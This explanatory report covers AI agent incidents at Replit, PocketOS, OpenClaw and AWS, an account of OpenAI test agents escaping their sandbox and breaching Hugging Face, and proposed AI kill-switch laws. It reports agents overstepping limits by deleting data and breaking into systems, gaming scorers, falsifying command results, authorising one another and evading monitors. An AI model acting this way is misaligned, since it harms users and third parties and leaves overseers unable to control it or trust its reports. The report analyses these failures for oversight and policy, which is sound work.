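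No one could have intervened in nine seconds, and most of the harm came later. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but his clients had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his clients rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane said on Sunday that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, became involved, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The loss formula for the refund shop omits recovery time, which accounted for nearly all the disruption in Crane's case.

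Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession. Futurism cautioned that his account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on that explanation. But Railway confirmed the central facts, that the agent issued the command and used a token it had found on the user's machine. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but he conceded that the process did not make the right choice obvious. These narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach. He does not say that they limit what it can do there, so a token for managing PocketOS's live web addresses might still have been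 able to delete its live database.

### The inbox that Summer Yue could not save from her phone

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through messages. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people want. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her main email account and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026).

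The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She published no exact time. Press reports say the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that it tried to delete them. The account is Yue's own, and the reports do not establish how many emails she recovered.

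An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails, apparently after losing an instruction to wait. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software can compact it by replacing earlier parts with a summary. Çıtak (2026) reported in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the large inbox triggered compaction, which removed the instruction.

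Yue had first tried OpenClaw for weeks on a smaller, less important inbox, where it worked well. That inbox may have been too small to produce a session long enough to need compacting. European trading firms have to test their systems at twice their recent peak volume. A similar test, on an inbox twice the size of the real one, might have exposed the problem.

### Kiro and the disputed outage at Amazon

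In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a service used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS wrote an internal report but has not published it.

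Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. In the statement, Amazon called the event brief but gave no duration, and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

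Amazon and the employees agree that permissions were too broad. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They added that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. The public accounts do not include Kiro's instructions or describe how anyone stopped it.

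The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders cannot settle either dispute without the internal report.

### Excess permission, written rules and stop messages

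Three different weaknesses contributed to these incidents, and a company can fix one of them while leaving the others in place.

| Incident | Permission beyond the task | Restriction that existed only as text | Stop order sent to the agent as a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could erase live data while developing an app | Instruction file and eleven warnings | The freeze itself, which the agent broke |
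| PocketOS | Token for web addresses could delete the database | Rules from Cursor and PocketOS | None, because the deletion was over in seconds |
| OpenClaw | Could delete emails when asked only for suggestions | "Don't action until I tell you to" | Messages from Yue's phone, without effect |
| Kiro | Engineer's role, broader than expected | Not public | Not public |

Restricting the agents' permissions was the only fix that could have prevented all the damage. OpenClaw, for instance, needed to read Yue's email to make suggestions, but it did not need permission to delete it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction to wait.

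The written restrictions failed in two ways. The agents at Replit and PocketOS had their instructions and violated them. Developers may reduce this kind of failure by training models to follow instructions more reliably. OpenClaw's model apparently no longer had the instruction, so even a model that always followed instructions could have deleted the emails. Preventing this second kind of failure would require either agent software that preserves the instruction or permission limits outside the model that make it unnecessary.

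A stop message has the same weakness as a written restriction, because both are text that the model has to read and obey. Crane's post cites another example from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. According to Crane, who was by then in dispute with Cursor, a Cursor employee attributed the failure to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning.

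Yue needed to stop the agent without relying on its cooperation. She was able to do this at the Mac mini, but only because she was close enough to run to it. If OpenClaw had its own credential for her email account, revoking that credential from her phone might also have worked.

A better way to stop the agent would have helped Yue much more than Crane. OpenClaw deleted her emails one after another, so stopping it earlier would have saved the rest. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved at least 180 of the 200 emails without any action from her, assuming the deletions took less than an hour. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in a single deletion.

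### Could a person or a script have done the same?

Amazon and Railway both describe their incidents as ordinary access problems. Amazon said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent's request to Railway got "the same answer a CI job would have". CI jobs are scripts that routinely build and release software.

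A post on Railway's support forum is strong evidence for this view. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer found two volumes attached to the same database and tried to remove one. He used the same delete command as in the PocketOS deletion and mistakenly chose the volume that held his production data (antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026)). He writes as if he made the choice himself and does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API, the interface through which programs send commands, deletes volumes immediately and permanently, without the 48-hour delay that applies on the company's website.

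The exchange also shows that Railway staff knew about the gap. When Crane reported his loss, Cooper first replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", but a Railway employee had explained to another customer less than two weeks earlier that the API worked that way.

The database software company Prisma says that older versions of its tools sometimes suggested a command that wipes the whole database, and that people followed the suggestion before agents did. Its tools also erase a scratch database at the start of certain runs, and if someone pastes the real database's address into the wrong setting, the tools erase the real one instead. Prisma gives the example of a developer who, in late July 2026, found every table in a production database empty ten minutes into an agent session. Prisma is promoting a new version that removes the scratch database, but it has little reason to exaggerate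 a danger in its older products.

These cases explain why the damage was possible, but they are less convincing as an explanation of why the agents acted as they did. The Railway customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. While working on a staging task, the agent took a credential from an unrelated file and used it for a purpose the credential's owner had never considered. An ordinary script uses the credentials its author gives it and runs the commands its author wrote, so a token in a forgotten file is much less dangerous to a company that runs only scripts.

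An employee could have found the token and misused it, but most employees would ask before deleting a disk to fix a login problem, and few would go ahead after eleven written warnings. Companies that give staff more access than their jobs require have long relied on that restraint. Abdelwahab concedes part of this point, writing that the link between the task and the resulting action is "looser" with agents, and that an agent may not distinguish staging from production when the API treats them alike.

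The Amazon employees' account also weakens the comparison with manual work. If changes normally needed a second person's approval but those made through Kiro did not, the agent had an engineer's permissions without the usual check. That would still be an access-control mistake, as Amazon says, but it would have come from how the company introduced its AI tools.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The public cases cannot be used to test that claim, because nobody knows how many commands agents run without trouble, and a deleted database attracts more attention than successful changes. But even with the same error rate, agents could cause more accidents than people because they perform more operations. Permissions that seemed safe for engineers can therefore be unsafe for agents. Suppose one in 10,000 operations on a live system is a destructive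 mistake. An engineer who performs 20 operations a day would make one about every 500 working days, while an agent that performs 500 a day would make one about every 20 days.

The companies are therefore right that better access control would have prevented most of the damage. But the agents contributed to it, because they made dangerous permissions more likely to cause harm. Replit's agent also gave false advice about recovery, which a faulty script would not have done.

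### What the vendors changed

OpenClaw's response was the smallest. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that its creator, Peter Steinberger, suggested Yue use the command "/stop", and objects that users should not need to know a special word. A fixed command can be more reliable than a request in ordinary language if software intercepts it before it reaches the model. But someone watching her emails disappear may not remember the command, and it does not limit the agent's power to delete.

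Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This restores the second approval that had reportedly been missing, although a reviewer can still approve a request without scrutiny, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed his warnings. Amazon mentions "numerous" other safeguards but does not describe them.

Replit made the most fundamental change, separating development databases from production ones. Masad announced this within days, but the company took longer to move some older apps. Apps copied from one another, and their published versions, could still share a database until Replit shut down those databases on June 8, 2026, more than ten months after Lemkin's loss. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. If a customer removes a whole production database by mistake, Replit can restore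 it within seven days.

The agent's work can still affect live data indirectly. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, which may remove a column that still contains data. Replit flags such changes, offers a test on a copy and waits for the customer's approval, so this protection depends on the customer reading the warning. According to the documentation, an app may also use another company's database. Replit's separation would not necessarily protect that database if the agent had the password.

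Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. A customer who leaves planning mode to fix one small thing lets the agent make changes again, unless the freeze itself removes that permission.

Railway's API now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, as its website already did, and customers can undo the deletion during that time. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab said the company would reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

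Crane had also asked Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete on its own, and suggested typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, so only the text message would reliably involve a human. Railway holds destructive changes for review when customers use its own agent, but Abdelwahab announced no such step for the API. One likely reason is that many companies have scripts that legitimately delete things unattended. A required confirmation would break those scripts, whereas a delay lets them keep running.

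The delay helps only if someone notices within two days and the deletion goes through Railway. A later customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help after a command inside his database had erased his tables of bookings, customers and financial records (docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply on the forum was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not reverse a command that the database had carried out. The customer had no backups of his own and was trying to reconstruct his data from the database's internal log. Replit's agent had also erased Lemkin's records with database commands, so Railway's new delay would not have protected them.

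## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent more than two days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents copied some private data and took control of internal machines, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it had ended.

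*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records.

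### What the agents were allowed to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into one practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It could run code in an isolated environment and install software from an internal server, but it was not allowed to use the internet or communicate with the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

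In the Replit and Summer Yue inbox cases, the restriction existed only as text. OpenAI had built an enforced boundary around its agents, but the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. A limit outside the model is still software, which these agents were unusually good at breaking.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. They expected the program to check for cheating, but OpenAI had not included such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

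OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the others. A tighter cap on each agent's total effort would probably have kept more of them within bounds, but the test would have measured their ability less completely.

The agents also accepted permission from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but the attack continued without them.

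### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its agents were leaving their test environments. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. An agent taking a hacking test ought to behave somewhat like an attacker, so the staff may have thought the activity was part of the test.

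Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the internal software server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a rebuilt server, which also erased the message board. Those in charge did not understand the messages' significance, though other staff had seen them in May and June. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar left a similar gap in information when they did not report using the cutout switches.

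OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, then given similar agents the same impossible exercises. The records that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 00:06 an agent had reached the internet again. By the next evening the agents had a new message board.

### Who noticed the attack, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The agents first extracted internal data early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI-assisted monitoring system found the intrusion by linking separate warning signs. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack that the company did not combine or prioritize in time.

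Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took from July 9 to 13, some of them on other companies' systems, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By noze's daily figures, about 94 percent of these actions took place before Monday, July 13, when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

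Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI detected unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. That match connected the two incidents, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

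| Interval | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data extracted to last recorded action in the attack | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| First data extracted to OpenAI's alert | July 11, 04:38 | July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to the start of its stop | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's attribution | July 16 | July 20 | 4 days |
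| Start of OpenAI's stop to shutdown of the last known copy of the model | July 19 | July 29 | 10 days |

When OpenAI's alert came, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days, and agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Stopping them faster after the alert would have helped OpenAI but not Hugging Face. At 14:43 on July 19, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents began reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

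### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own and was made after the fact. Paging responders also does not guarantee that they will stop a run. Responders had received a warning on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

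The records that monitors read may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. These cases were all small tests that the agents intended for the scoring program, not for human investigators. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see.

OpenAI's most important change is that responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. If OpenAI had applied the rule on July 19 and paged someone as soon as the alert sounded, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents started reading the secrets.

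The rule will sometimes halt harmless work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company is also building a system that will end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

### Stopping many agents at once

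At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them, but could not establish what it was. All eleven agents they had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but other agents could still read the shared messages and use the credentials that earlier agents had posted, and they continued the attack until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

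Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by revoking credentials and cutting network access, but it had no control over the agents themselves. One agent mistook the resulting errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Over the next six days, agents kept attacking OpenAI's network. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

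OpenAI therefore had to deal with everything that could outlast an individual agent:

| What could outlast a stopped agent | What OpenAI did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents taking the test | Stopped the active runs, then blocked new ones | July 19–20 |
| Shared messages and files | Disabled 311 storage areas used for messages | July 20 |
| Accounts that agents had created | Removed 22 administrator accounts | July 20 |
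| Routes to other systems | Initially denied all outbound network access from these environments | July 20 |
| The model in other projects | Shut down the model family, then found another copy | July 23–29 |

The extra copy of the model turned up six days after staff had reported that all work by that model family was shut down. A company cannot stop every copy of a model unless it knows where each one is running. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or exercise, which suggests that responders in July had no single switch for doing so.

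Limits on individual agents would also have missed much of the activity. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over five days, which may not look alarming in one agent's record. But the agents split their files into pieces, so the internal server received more than a million entries. The server was meant to supply software, so if OpenAI had counted new entries across all agents, the total could have raised an alarm long before the server crashed on July 4.

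### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this more than a month later, in August, and reported it to the Australian government in September. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made its attribution nine days after data was first extracted, and its staff had Hugging Face's public disclosure to compare with their own evidence.

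OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it discovered it, but did not tell the Australian government until the month after it learned of the access. The stopping-time formula leaves out this delay because telling a victim does not halt an agent. But system owners cannot replace exposed credentials or look for damage until they know about the intrusion. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

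### Pauses in training and a shelved release

After the breach, OpenAI also halted its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each project before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

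The August pause was also a response to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk policy. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did some work on Astra that already met the new security standards. Other projects had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded systems, and safety research had priority. According to OpenAI, its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26 while the company gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards.

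OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. That condition had no measurable threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met it.

During this pause, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a release protects the public from a model's mistakes in everyday use, but internal use needs its own limits, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

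OpenAI made all these decisions itself. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. However, the breach has prompted bills that would require a way to shut systems down.

Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from the repaired systems. The agents succeeded in some cases, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that they moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. Because the agents could look for routes OpenAI didn't know about, this was a much better test than the one in July, when OpenAI restarted after closing the routes it knew about.

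OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. It announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened, and as of December 2026 that announcement was still the latest public account of the pause. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

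## Laws that would require an off switch for AI

In July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its agents, because no American AI law gave officials the power to order either. Aviation regulators have such a power, and the FAA used an emergency order to ground the 737 MAX in 2019. On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to create a similar power over AI.

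The federal government had already forced one AI model off the market six weeks earlier, but it had used export controls to do so.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. A version with some safeguards lifted, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5's filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

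Perez recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a filter to block the bypass and restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned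 on June 30 and was available worldwide on July 1, after about 18 days.

The order was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too, because Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners. Even so, this was a mild test of how a shutdown affects users. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Suspending a model that companies had used in their products for a year would be far more disruptive.

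### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

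The revenue test could exempt the newest models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so if the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for Fable 5 in June 2026. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions every year.

The computing test will also loosen if prices fall. If the price of cloud computing halves, a model has to use twice as much of it to reach $100 million and be covered. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this by using a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives as 100 septillion.

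### Capabilities, triggers and orders

Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the system from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency reports that companies would have to be able to take some of these measures, but under the bill the department would decide whether to require them.

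The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's wording is narrower in one respect, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Any of these would count:

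- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

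Of the bill's triggers, only the one for deaths and economic damage requires harm. Read literally, the others could cover a system that hides one trivial action from a monitor. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. The bill excludes tests, but if models behave the same way in ordinary use, covered incidents could be common, and the Secretary would have wide discretion over which ones to act on.

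An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company keeps control of the switch and must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Perez finds this gap in nearly all existing rules on stopping AI, and it was a practical problem in June, when Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy the government.

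Breaking the general requirements could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of defiance would cost a company that barely met the revenue test a full year's revenue from the system, but would cost a company earning $50 billion a year from its system 1 percent of that revenue.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July breach

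OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and worked around the restrictions on them, which matches the bill's description of a loss of control. But the bill covers only incidents that take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and these agents were taking a test.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied because the test was still running. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left when they broke into another company's servers. The department would have the better argument, because an exclusion for tests is meant to let developers look for dangerous behaviour without triggering an emergency order, and that purpose no longer applies once the behaviour damages an outsider. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way.

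The coverage tests are a bigger obstacle. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in early July. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, Sol would have been exempt because it had earned nothing in 2025. An order that covered Sol would still have left the research model running.

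The power would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face. Nobody knew which company should receive an order until OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, six days after it shut down the last known copy of the model. An earlier order might have helped government inspectors find that copy sooner during the clean-up.

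The bill would cover the event that prompted it if Congress extended it to models that a company uses only internally and limited the testing exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

The bill also fits the Fable 5 suspension poorly. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the suspension in support of the bill because Commerce had needed an export law to hold back dangerous models. But getting around a model's safeguards would not trigger any of the bill's four conditions unless serious harm followed. The bill leaves export controls unchanged, so the government could order another suspension like the one in June without following the new procedure.

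### Objections to a government off switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the power to shut down AI "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, especially because people use the technology to communicate. The article also mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears about free speech.

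The sponsors mainly reply that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The proportionality rule, the report to Congress and the right to go to court are real protections, and the June order had none of them, as far as the public could see. But the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, and a company must obey while it appeals, so a wrongful order could keep a service offline for weeks. Making orders expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extends them would reduce this risk without delaying the first response.

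Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. His concern has some basis, because the bill requires a company to have a shutdown capability but not to hold regular drills. European trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year, and Homeland Security could write a similar requirement into its rules.

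So far, though, competition has not led most organisations to adopt a working switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. These organisations are mostly users of AI, not the large developers that the bill covers. Still, the survey weakens the argument that a legal minimum would hold back a high voluntary standard.

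Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work overnight at businesses that depend on a model. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill does not separately require the Secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself. A hospital that has replaced a manual process with an AI service could be harmed more by the shutdown than by the fault that prompted it.

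Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that anyone could find every copy of an AI system on phones, laptops and networks. A developer can stop the copies on its own servers but cannot recall published or stolen weights. The bill would cover another company hosting a published model only if that company met the revenue test itself. Thierer notes that foreign systems are also largely out of reach. Despite these serious limits, the switch would still have some use because customers reach many of the most capable models only through the developer's own service.

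Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security and supports a kill switch, told ITPro that it would not address every risk but would set a minimum safeguard for emergencies. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five advocacy groups that back the bill, including the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Rival bills and the position in December 2026

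Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require companies that sell advanced models in the US to build in a kill switch, but let them decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, which needed every senator's consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee because he thought another study would cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

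Kennedy's approach avoids the danger of government misuse, but it would change little in a case like OpenAI's. OpenAI was already able to stop its agents in June, when staff saw the first warnings but let the test continue.

The FRONTIER Act would have fit the breach better. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI *development* if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could cover an unreleased research model, and the Secretary could act before an incident. Officials would still have needed to know what was happening inside OpenAI, which is perhaps why the bill also provides for outside assessments.

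| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company itself | Fast-track attempt blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Under revision |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; it calls for technical standards for controlling agents | Introduced in September |
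| National AI Charter Act | Federal inspectors | Outline only |

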